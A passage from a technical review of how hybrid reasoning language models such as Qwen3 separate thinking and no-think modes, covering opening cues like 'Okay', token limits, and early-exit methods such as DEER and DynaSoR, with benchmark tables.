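Even when the underlying question stays the same, a model is more likely to respond without visible working if the prompt proposes an answer than if the model has to produce the number itself. The similar accuracy in the first two rows is less informative, because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right but at most about a quarter of the multiple-choice ones. The effect was much weaker for Qwen3-4B, whose answer-only rate rose from 3.7% on multiple choice to 12.1% on yes/no.

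The share of bare answers also varied by subject. On the original four-option MMLU questions, Qwen3-32B gave bare answers to 95.5% of humanities questions but only 36.4% of those in science, technology and mathematics. It gave a bare answer to every sociology question and to none in abstract algebra. Shuffling the options or replacing their letters with numbers had little effect.

Multiple-choice questions are not always safe to answer without reasoning. The strict instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU as a whole by only 2 points. But on the multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, it raised the answer-only rate to 94.1% and reduced accuracy from 77.8% to 52.9%. Whether a question requires calculation is probably a better guide than its format to whether the model can skip reasoning.

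### Training a cleaner separation

If a hybrid model keeps reasoning in no-think mode, its developer can try to separate the two modes better during training. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* examined how well Qwen3 separates them and which supervised fine-tuning choices help.

The separation between Qwen3's think and no-think modes is partial. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote 11,395 tokens per response in think mode and 4,062 in no-think mode. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, wrote 1,729. No-think mode also removed more than 98% of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of mind, on each of three tests. The older model wrote none. Some of no-think mode's extra length compared with the older model may reflect that Qwen3 is newer and solves more problems, with 24.0% correct compared with 6.7%. The prompt in the published example also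 asked the model to reason step by step, so some working was to be expected.

The researchers used a language model as a judge here too, but its results are hard to interpret. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that the judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of Qwen3's no-think responses. *Path-Lock Expert*, largely from the same team, gives identical figures but says they cover only responses that contained words like "wait". The judge also consistently found no reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH-500 answers, which averaged 703 tokens. Those answers almost certainly contained calculations, which GPT-5.5 would have counted as reasoning under the rules in *Thinking Inertia*. Rates of "reasoning" from the two projects are therefore not comparable.

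To find out what helps, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mixtures of examples with and without thinking. Each of four changes shortened its no-think responses to MATH-500.

| Change in training | Average no-think tokens | No-think accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for the two modes (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
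| Two no-think examples per think example, instead of roughly equal numbers (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking examples first, then the mixture (20,000 examples) | 2,214 → 870 | 60.1% → 47.3% |

The last change resembles the order Qwen's developers used. The researchers suggest that a model trained on everything at once has to learn how and when to reason at the same time, and that the long thinking examples dominate. They didn't test this explanation directly.

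The final recipe combined the larger dataset of 140,000 examples with training in two phases. Compared with training on 80,000 mixed examples, it cut the average no-think response on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and the count of words like "wait" from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%. Most of the reduction in length came from the extra data, since the larger dataset brought the average down to 776 tokens without the second phase. The recipe kept the same questions for both modes because using each one twice allowed a larger dataset.

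Shorter responses sometimes came with lower accuracy. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.4% on MATH-500 with 641 tokens per response, so the finished hybrid was about 12 points worse in no-think mode than the model it started from. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, the recipe halved the length of no-think responses, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. Many of the earlier correct answers probably depended on the reasoning that had leaked into them. Later training can also bring reasoning back into the answer, as Zhu and colleagues found for reinforcement learning and *Thinking Leakage* reports for several other methods.

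Wang and colleagues changed the network itself. In each layer of the model, they replaced the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, with two copies, one for each mode. The control flag in the prompt determines which copy runs. They trained this design and an ordinary hybrid from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data. Compared with the ordinary hybrid, the split design shortened no-think responses on AIME 2024 from 8,665 tokens to 4,101, reduced words like "wait" from 6.0 per response to 0.35, and raised accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. Its no-think responses were still more than twice as long as those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

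## Starting reasoning with an opening word

An empty thinking block turns reasoning off in Qwen3, but the word "Okay" after the block turns much of it back on. An opening cue is a word or short token sequence that has this kind of effect at the start of a response. Yang and colleagues tested the cue on Qwen3-8B by starting its responses in five ways.

| Start of the response | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–24 | GPQA | Uses of "wait" on MATH-500 |
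|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking block (no-think mode) | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 2,082 |
| Opening think tag, then "Okay" (think mode) | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% | 81,367 |
| "Okay" with no tag | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% | 80,272 |
| An invented "reason" tag, then "Okay" | 94.0% | 72.7% | 56.6% | 81,075 |
| Empty thinking block, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% | 33,724 |

In think mode, the opening tag and the word "Okay" usually appear together, so it is unclear from ordinary use which of them starts the reasoning. With "Okay" and no tag, accuracy stayed within two points of think mode on all three tests and the model wrote "wait" about as often, so the tag isn't needed. The invented tag did equally well on mathematics but lost about four points on GPQA.

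The format in the last row differs from no-think mode only in the added "Okay", which raised accuracy by 9 points on MATH-500, 34 on AIME and 10 on GPQA. The table can't prove that this particular word is necessary, because it has no row in which an open thinking block starts with a different word. But in a similar format with "We" in place of "Okay", the model scored 82.2% on MATH-500, about the same as in no-think mode.

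Opening the response with "Okay" only partly reverses the effect of the empty thinking block. On GPQA, the model wrote "wait" 78% as often as in think mode but recovered less than half of the accuracy lost in no-think mode, so a response can read like careful reasoning without most of the benefit.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid et al., 2026) reports similar results on two other sizes of Qwen3. Adding a blank line and "Okay" after an empty thinking block raised MATH-500 accuracy from 84.2% to 91.7% on the 4B model and from 87.3% to 93.5% on the 14B model, and roughly doubled response length. With thinking on, the same cue made no difference, presumably because the model was about to write something similar anyway.

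### Opening cues in base models

Qwen's developers trained Qwen3 to reason, so "Okay" might only select a mode that this training created. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments on two base models, Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and the base version of Qwen3-14B, neither of which has a think mode.

The cue for Olmo is a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". It is two tokens long because the full stop and the blank line form a single token. The cue starts with a full stop because the last sentence of the prompt lacks one, and a base model tends to finish the sentence first. The cue for Qwen3-14B is "Alright" and a comma. For each model, the table compares the base model alone, the base model with its cue, and a version trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

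| Model and test | Base model, no cue | Base model, cue | After reinforcement learning, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
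| Qwen3-14B, HumanEval | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

A two-token opening matches or beats reinforcement learning in most rows, but the trained Olmo model is still well ahead on AIME problems. The trained Qwen3-14B is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because Wang and colleagues trained it themselves for only 300 steps on 7,500 problems. A cue chosen on mathematics doesn't always suit other tasks. For example, "Alright," made Qwen3-14B slightly worse at programming.

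The gains are so large partly because a base model often doesn't work through the problem. In one MATH-500 problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the task is to find the total number of students. When the response began with "Answer", Olmo immediately wrote the wrong answer, 1002. When it began with "Okay", the model worked through the problem in 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251. Olmo could already solve most MATH-500 problems some of the time. With 16 attempts at each, it solved 94.0% of them without the cue and 95.4% with it, so on this test the cue mainly makes correct solutions more frequent.

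Explicit instructions to reason scored higher than no cue but well below the two-token cues. Wang and colleagues used GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, to write a prefill for each model, and gave it feedback on which answers were correct. For Olmo it produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0% on MATH-500, and for Qwen3-14B it produced a 64-token instruction, which scored 79.3%. They ran the optimiser only once per model, so a better instruction may exist.

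### Searching for a cue

The best cue varies between models and even between prompts for the same model. Wang and colleagues found theirs with a search that needs practice problems but no correct answers:

1. Beam search proposes openings. It extends partial openings one token at a time and keeps the 40 most probable, averaged over 100 training problems. After two tokens, the 20 most probable openings become the candidates.
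2. For each candidate, the model writes 16 responses to each of 30 training problems. With 20 candidates, this comes to 9,600 responses.
3. A program extracts the final answers and measures how much the 16 responses to each problem agree. Responses with no answer count as one shared answer.
4. The search discards any candidate that leaves many more questions unanswered than the uncued model does (over 10 percentage points more), then selects the one with the most agreement.

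The measure of agreement is Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and rises as they spread out. For a problem x and an opening c, let p(a) be the share of responses that give the answer a. The entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over all the different answers. The search picks the opening with the lowest H, averaged over the 30 problems.

Suppose that with "Okay", 14 of 16 responses to a problem give the answer 12 and two give 10. The shares are 0.875 and 0.125, so H = 0.875 × 0.19 + 0.125 × 3, or about 0.54 bits. With "The", eight responses give 12, four give 10, two give 6 and two give no answer. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. "Okay" has the lower H, so the search would rank it above "The" on this problem. In the actual search on Olmo, the selected cue averaged 0.44 bits, compared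 with 1.46 for the uncued model.

The method relies on correct answers matching each other more often than wrong ones do, since a problem usually has many possible wrong answers. To check the result, Wang and colleagues tested 500 openings on MATH-500 itself. The selected opening ranked eighth with 77.3%, and the best scored 78.4%.

But responses can agree without being correct. The opening "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy of Olmo's 20 candidates, at 0.80 bits, yet it scored only 6.3% on MATH-500. In one example, the model restated the task and listed the steps of a solution without calculating the answer. The search failed completely on Llama-3.1-8B, which gave no readable answer in 94% of its uncued responses. The lowest-entropy candidate for that model was the end-of-text token, because empty responses are all identical. None of the openings tested on that model helped much. The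 cue that the search selects therefore needs checking on a few problems with known answers.

### Openings and reinforcement learning

The probability that a model writes an opening c and then a continuation y, given a prompt x, is a product of two factors:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The probability that a model writes the opening c followed by y is the probability that it starts with c multiplied by the probability that it then continues with y. Prefilling c removes the first factor and leaves the second unchanged. A model can therefore score badly because it rarely starts with a suitable opening, even if it would continue well after one.

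When Olmo answers MATH-500 questions without a cue, its overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy with each opening, weighted by how often it uses that opening.

| How the uncued response begins | Share of responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop, blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

The weighted average score is 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6, or about 41.5%. If the model always began with the blank line and nothing else changed, it would score roughly 72%. Prefilling only the full stop and blank line gave 76.6%, almost as high as the score with the full cue. The blank line works because Olmo follows it with "Okay" 95% of the time, whereas after a single line break it often writes "Answer" or "Problem". Prefilling a space followed by "Okay" works nearly as well, at 74.9%, but the model would almost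 never write that there unprompted.

Reinforcement learning could make good openings more likely or improve what the model writes after them. Wang and colleagues concluded that in their experiments it mostly made good openings more likely. Training raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of Qwen3-14B's cue from 0.04 to 0.58. When the researchers gave the base and trained models the same preceding text, the models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first two positions and only slightly after that.

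In the most direct test, one version of Olmo wrote the opening of the response and the other wrote the rest. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

On this test, nearly all of the trained model's gain came from the opening. When it had to continue from an opening written by the base model, it did hardly better than the base model.

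Wang and colleagues limit the claim to reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Most released reasoning models go through several training stages, which may add abilities that no opening word can elicit. The failure on Llama shows that the effect also depends on the model. Olmo may be an especially favourable case because its training text contained many examples of written-out reasoning that began with "Okay". When Wang and colleagues replaced that word with "chicken" in the data, "Chicken" worked as a cue.

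An independent experiment suggests that the claim is too strong for harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Prefilling the base model's response with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. Prefilling "Alright, I" raised it to only 11.6%.

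They then had the base model write responses, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and brought accuracy to 18.4%. All of these responses also began with "Alright", so the later substitutions added 5.2 points to what the opening word achieved alone. Small differences between the models after the opening can evidently add up over thousands of tokens.

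The estimate of one third is rough, because the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. "Alright" may also not be the best cue for this model. Wang and colleagues searched for cues on the same base model and selected "To determine", which recovered about four-fifths of the MATH-500 gain from their own training run. Still, the AIME result fits the earlier table, where the cue gave Olmo only about half the improvement of reinforcement learning on AIME 2024. Better openings seem to explain most of the gain on moderately hard problems, while later choices seem to matter more on the hardest ones, at least for these two models.

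### Do cues just buy longer responses?

The cue lengthened Olmo's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, so the gain might come from the extra computation alone, but several results are evidence against this explanation.

A few of the search's candidate openings produced about twice as many tokens as the "Okay" cue and scored below the uncued model. Random words had a similar effect. Responses that began with a blank line and "marginBottom", a web design term, averaged 11,540 tokens and 33.3% accuracy. Starting with "To", by contrast, cut the median length from 740 tokens to 368 and raised accuracy from 41.5% to 56.7%.

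Wang and colleagues also compared the responses at equal token limits, cutting off each response at the limit and counting it as correct only if a correct final answer had already appeared. Olmo did better with the cue than without it at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards, and with the cue it matched the trained model's accuracy at about half the token limit. The cue needs enough tokens to help, so these results don't support using it when only a few hundred are available.

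Using the extra tokens to generate more responses was also less efficient. Without the cue, Olmo needed a majority vote over nine responses to match the accuracy of one cued response, and used 6.7 times as many tokens. Qwen3-14B needed 18 responses and 8.7 times as many tokens.

In models that already reason at length, it is harder to rule out longer thinking as the reason an opening word improves accuracy. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three R1-Distill models, which usually begin their thinking with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" led to much longer thinking. To separate the first word's effect from that of the text after it, they took the first 50 tokens of an existing response, replaced only the first word and let the model continue. When "Okay" replaced "To" or "First" in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's thinking on MATH-500,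 the remaining thinking grew from an average of 337 tokens to 2,272, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to 78.1%. The effect was still large when they kept 199 tokens of the original text after the changed word.

Length and accuracy rose together in this experiment, so the word may have helped only by prolonging the reasoning. Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy much. When "First" replaced "Okay" or "Alright" in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's thinking, the remaining thinking shrank from 2,960 tokens to 1,652, but accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.1%.

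### The cue has to come early

Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo's responses to MATH-500. The word nearly doubles accuracy when it starts the response, but can do harm when inserted a few paragraphs later.

| Where "Okay" was inserted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 38% |
| Paragraph 1 or 2 | 69–71% |
| Paragraphs 3 to 6 | 23–30% |

They suggest that the preceding text determines whether the cue can start reasoning. By the third paragraph, a base model has probably often answered or drifted away from the problem, so "Okay" continues that text instead of starting a solution. Adding the cue partway through is therefore a poor way to fix a response that has gone wrong.

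Opening the second paragraph with "Okay" is early enough to help, even when the model writes the word itself. Olmo first used "Okay" to open the second paragraph in 125 of 2,000 uncued responses. Of those 125, 64% were correct, compared with 42% overall. One problem asked which way a skater faces after starting out facing north and turning 2,250 degrees to the right. In one attempt, the model repeated the instructions about the answer format, began a new paragraph with "Okay", subtracted six full turns and correctly answered east. Its other three attempts didn't include "Okay", and all three failed.

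The characters just before the word matter less on mathematics. Olmo scored 76.9% with "Okay" after a blank line, 74.9% after a space and 70.6% after a single line break. These characters can matter much more on other tasks. For harmful requests, using a space instead of a blank line changed how often Olmo refused.

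## Shortening the thinking phase: mixed cues, token limits and forced endings

A response with full thinking can use several times as many tokens as one with an empty thinking block, and many questions need an amount of thinking in between. A user can mix the cues of think mode and no-think mode at the start of the response, cap the number of thinking tokens, or run software that ends the thinking once the model seems to have settled on an answer. These methods may save fewer tokens than expected, because a model whose thinking ends early may continue reasoning in its answer.

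### Mixing the cues of both modes

Mid-Think combines Qwen3's empty thinking block with the opening word of think mode. Yang and colleagues prefill the response with the following text, in this order:

1. an opening think tag, a double line break and a closing think tag, which make up the empty thinking block
2. another double line break
3. a new opening tag, such as "reason", which isn't part of the model's usual format
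4. a line break and the word "Okay"

The model reasons from there, writes a closing "reason" tag and then gives its answer. The new tag probably does little more than mark where the reasoning ends. Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% on MATH-500 with it, the same score as with an empty block and "Okay" alone. Tags named "begin" and "less think" worked about as well.

Yang and colleagues compared Mid-Think with other training-free methods on Qwen3-14B, using MATH-500.

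| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No-think mode | 86.3% | 899 |
| Mid-Think | 92.1% | 2,589 |
| Limit of 2,000 tokens | 89.6% | 2,673 |
| Limit of 3,000 tokens | 91.2% | 3,315 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 90.8% | 3,793 |
| Limit of 5,000 tokens | 92.2% | 4,136 |
| Prompt asking for brevity | 91.2% | 3,131 |
| Think mode | 94.4% | 4,904 |

Mid-Think used 47% fewer tokens than think mode and lost 2.3 points. A token limit had to be as high as 5,000 to match its accuracy, and then took 60% more tokens. Mid-Think's lead in accuracy over the brevity prompt and the 4,000-token limit is only about one point, or five or six problems out of 500, so the shorter responses are the more reliable advantage. (The 2,000-token limit applies only to the thinking, which is how the average response can be longer than that.)

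Mid-Think loses much more accuracy on harder tests and on some models without a no-think mode.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no-think | Accuracy, Mid-Think | Accuracy, think | Tokens, Mid-Think | Tokens, think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2022–24 | 22.9% | 58.7% | 74.4% | 10,862 | 15,792 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 39.4% | 53.9% | 63.1% | 1,763 | 7,799 |
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 46.8% | 62.7% | 72.3% | 2,147 | 8,959 |
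| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 40.8% | 49.7% | 65.9% | 2,212 | 9,931 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 60.8% | 72.6% | 85.6% | 2,062 | 4,345 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 68.2% | 74.6% | 86.8% | 1,655 | 3,957 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | 75.6% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 3,333 | 4,031 |

On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between no-think and think modes. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did no better on MATH-500. Phi-4-mini-reasoning kept nearly all its accuracy, but its responses were only 17% shorter.

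Mid-Think gives only one intermediate level of thinking, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that users can't ask for, say, 10% or 70% of the usual amount. In these tests, responses ranged from 22% to 83% of their usual length, depending on the model and the questions. Changing the tag makes only a small difference. On AIME, "begin" scored 2.6 points higher than "reason" and used about 850 more tokens.

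### Fixed token limits

A token limit, such as Qwen3's thinking budget, lets the user set the maximum number of thinking tokens. At the limit, software closes the thinking block and the model answers from what it has written so far. This is one form of budget forcing, a term that also covers prolonging the thinking. Stating the limit in the prompt instead is much less reliable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens on average when the prompt asked it to stay within 256.

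How the software closes the thinking block can matter. Qwen3's software adds a sentence about limited time before the end-of-thinking tag. The software for Nemotron Nano 2, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, waits up to 500 tokens for a line break before inserting the tag, so that the model can finish its sentence. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that before training for such endings, the model sometimes wrote a longer answer to make up for the missing thinking, and sometimes kept thinking and later wrote a second end-of-thinking tag.

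Both problems disappeared after the developers added training examples in which they had cut the thinking to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens but kept the original final answer. For a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), they cut 3% of the thinking examples to various lengths. Qwen's developers did no such training, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. A limit that works well on one model may therefore work badly on another whose developers trained it differently.

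A limit on thinking also differs from a limit on the whole response, which can run out before the model answers. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared a 512-token limit on the whole response with separate limits of 512 tokens for thinking and 1,500 for the answer. With separate limits, the share of Qwen3-14B's responses that were cut off fell by 53 to 97 percentage points on three tests, and the share with a readable answer rose by 53 to 78 points. Part of this improvement must come from the larger total limit.

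#### Generous limits

A generous token limit is a useful safeguard. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares Mellum2 with small Qwen models, reports that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never closed the thinking block. It warns that these models are expensive to run and score close to zero without a limit, so Mellum2's developers capped thinking at 32,000 tokens.

Limiting thinking tokens can also raise accuracy. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a limit of about 13,000 thinking tokens raised a multimodal model's score from 67.5% to 70.3% on VideoMME, a video test, and from 80.3% to 82.8% on MathVista-Mini, which combines mathematics with images. NVIDIA's developers suggest that the limit ended repetitive loops. It also left room for an answer, since the model could otherwise use its entire allowance of 16,384 tokens on thinking.

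#### Why one limit doesn't suit every problem

A tight limit works poorly on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Suppose a model normally thinks for 1,500 tokens on an easy problem, although 300 would be enough, and needs 6,000 on a hard one. A limit of 2,000 saves no tokens on the easy problem and stops the model a third of the way through the hard one. Lowering the limit to 300 removes the unnecessary thinking on the easy problem but stops the hard one even earlier.

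Yang and colleagues found that shortening the thinking reduces accuracy much more on some benchmarks than on others. They let Qwen3-14B finish its thinking, kept only the first part, and had the model answer from that. Keeping half reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 92.8% on MATH-500, from 74.4% to 54.7% on AIME, and from 63.1% to 46.9% on GPQA. This procedure is a good baseline for Mid-Think, but it can't save tokens because the model has to generate all the thinking before the experimenter knows where half of it ends. On MATH-500, Mid-Think did about as well as keeping 40% of the thinking. On GPQA, it scored 53.9% at about 1,760 tokens, compared with 41.5% for truncated thinking of similar length.

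In the bomb game in *Sanzaru*, allowing up to 4,096 tokens of thinking helped more teams act in time but didn't make their actions more accurate. Compared with no thinking, it reduced timeouts from 75 to 41 in 216 episodes, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. The large improvement came only when the experimenters removed the limit.

Problems within a single test also differ in how much thinking they need. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's thinking at different points and had it answer. With only the first 20% of its thinking, the model still solved 60.8% of the MATH-500 problems it normally solves, and 35.1% of the GPQA ones. On AIME 2024, about three quarters of the problems had at least one cutting point that led to the correct answer, and over a third had one in the first half of the thinking. These AIME figures are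 an upper limit on what early stopping could achieve, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the points. Trying several points also gives the model several chances to be right.

### Choosing when to stop

Early exit replaces the fixed limit with a test of whether the model has settled on an answer. Yang, Si and colleagues called their version DEER. It works as follows:

1. The model thinks until it writes "Wait", which often marks a check or a change of approach.
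2. The software replaces "Wait" with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a short trial answer.
3. The software measures the model's confidence in that answer.
4. If confidence is above a threshold, usually 0.95, the software removes the trial answer and inserts the end-of-thinking tag. Otherwise it restores "Wait" and the thinking continues.

For a trial answer of n tokens, the confidence is

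C = (1/n) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where pₜ is the probability of the most likely token at position t. If the three tokens of a trial answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, C is 0.98 and the thinking ends. If the middle probability is 0.60 instead, C is 0.86 and the thinking continues.

On four R1-Distill models, DEER shortened responses by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The conference version, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2026), reports responses 19.1% to 80.1% shorter across 11 models, again with slightly higher accuracy.

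The accuracy gains are somewhat suspect because the full-thinking scores in the 2025 version are low. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 24.8% on GPQA, about what random guessing would get, whereas *The Zero-Step Thinking* measured 47.5% for the same model. The 1.5B model got 5.6%, which suggests that many of its responses never reached a readable answer. In one published example, the model found the correct answer at the first step, then checked it repeatedly and never gave a final answer. Early exit makes the model answer in cases like this, but a higher token limit or different sampling settings might also work in some of them.

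The confidence threshold also doesn't transfer well between models. Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) found that on MATH-500 it was better to ignore confidence and check whether the model itself writes the end-of-thinking tag after the trial answer. DEER's released code now applies both tests, according to *DoubtLess* (2026), and makes at most ten attempts per problem. *LYNX* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B is less confident in its trial answers, so DEER stops it much less often.

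Programs are also difficult because their long predictable stretches raise the average probability, which can hide a single low-probability token. Yang, Si and colleagues found that a higher threshold improved accuracy on code but saved fewer tokens.

DynaSoR, an earlier method, looks for a stable answer instead of a confident one. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, interrupt the model at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens. They add a sentence in which the model appears to have suddenly found the answer, record what it writes next, and delete both before the thinking resumes. At the k-th interruption, the software calculates how many of the last w answers match the newest one:

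Cₖ = (number of matching answers among the last w) / w

The thinking ends when Cₖ reaches a chosen threshold. With w = 3 and a threshold of 1, the answers 12, 15, 15 give Cₖ = 2/3, so the model continues. If the next answer is also 15, the last three all match and the model stops thinking. The software ignores any answer that comes with words such as "wait" or "hmm".

Fu and colleagues found that on AMC 2023, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of about 2,700 tokens but could usually give the correct answer after 830. The practical savings were smaller because a stopping rule can't check whether an answer is correct and has to wait until the model has given the same one several times. Hao AI Lab, the research group behind DynaSoR, reports that the method cut DeepSeek-R1's token use by 24% on AMC and 12% on AIME without lowering accuracy. If a model repeats a wrong answer, however, DynaSoR can stop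 it before it corrects the mistake.

### Reasoning after the inserted tag

Both methods choose when to stop the thinking phase, but the model may keep reasoning. Yang, Si and colleagues had already noticed that QwQ-32B often kept reasoning after DEER inserted the end-of-thinking tag. Koh and colleagues studied the problem in four models on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, AIME and GPQA. They inserted the tag using DEER and a version of DynaSoR that stops after three matching answers at intervals of 256 tokens, and counted the responses in which the model wrote a second tag.

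| Model | Method | Accuracy | Thinking tokens | Answering tokens | Second tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-14B | Full thinking | 76.9% | 4,156 | 547 | 0% |
| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 73.3% | 3,262 | 1,252 | 16.3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | DynaSoR | 74.0% | 2,284 | 1,761 | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Full thinking | 83.5% | 5,510 | 822 | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 82.9% | 3,743 | 917 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 73.3% | 2,004 | 1,786 | 2.8% |
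| QwQ-32B | Full thinking | 83.1% | 4,868 | 636 | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 83.2% | 2,707 | 2,282 | 33.9% |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 84.2% | 2,092 | 2,055 | 22.8% |

The figures are averages over the five tests, each with equal weight. With DEER, QwQ-32B's average rate was 33.9%, but its rate across all responses was about 19%, because 1,319 of the 2,087 questions came from GSM8K, where the rate was low.

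A second tag appeared only when software, rather than the model, had inserted the first one, even if the thinking had just reached its token limit. Second tags became more common as more reasoning was removed. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500, the rate was low when early exit removed less than 20% of the thinking and about 40% when it removed more than 90%.

The text before the second tag looks like ordinary thinking. In the affected AIME responses from R1-Distill-14B with DEER, it had a median length of 4,674 tokens, with 22 uses of "Wait", while the text after the tag had 463 tokens and no uses. Across the five tests, responses that had lost more thinking tended to have more text before the second tag, with a correlation of 0.67. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination, because the format indicates that the thinking has ended when it has not.

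Continued reasoning in the answer can cancel most of the savings from ending thinking early, so early-exit methods need to be measured on the whole response. DEER cut QwQ-32B's thinking by 44%, but its answers became more than three times as long, so the total fell by only 9%. For R1-Distill-14B, thinking fell by 22% and the total by 4%. Qwen3-14B kept most of its saving, with 32% less thinking and 26% fewer tokens in total. None of these totals includes the trial answers, and the early-exit runs allowed somewhat longer answers than the full-thinking runs.

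Accuracy didn't generally improve either. Qwen3-14B lost 10 points with DynaSoR, and R1-Distill-1.5B, which rarely wrote a second tag, lost 8 to 9 points with both methods.

Searching for a second tag catches most, but not all, of the leaked reasoning. With DEER, 513 of QwQ-32B's answers contained the word "Wait". Of these, 387 had a second tag, 90 ended without one, and 36 hit the token limit. None of R1-Distill-1.5B's 29 answers with "Wait" had a second tag. Also counting "Wait" and monitoring answer length would catch such cases.

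### Making the model attend to the tag

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models paid too little attention to the inserted tag. When a language model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence. The researchers added a constant α to the tag's score before the model converted scores into weights. They did this throughout the answering phase. If the tag would normally have weight A, its new weight is

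A′ = e^α × A / (1 − A + e^α × A)

With α = 4, e^α is about 55, so a weight of 0.1% becomes about 5%.

For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, this bias reduced the average rate of second tags from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved answer length. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%. The same bias on the token just before the tag made the problem worse, and biasing the opening think tag had no clear effect. These results are good evidence that attention to the end-of-thinking tag helps end the reasoning in this model.

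It worked less well on QwQ-32B, where a weaker bias (α = 2) reduced the rate with DEER only from 33.9% to 28.0% and lowered accuracy by 2 points. That model wrote a second tag in 60.3% of responses even after an empty thinking block, so Koh and colleagues think it learned to do this in training.

The average for R1-Distill-14B obscures a drawback. The researchers split the MATH-500 problems into the 99 on which the model had written a second tag and the other 401.

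| MATH-500 problems | Accuracy without bias | Accuracy with bias | Second tag with bias | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 with a second tag | 91.9% | 79.8% | 19.2% | 1,678 → 777 tokens |
| 401 without one | 86.3% | 89.5% | 1.0% | 627 → 376 tokens |

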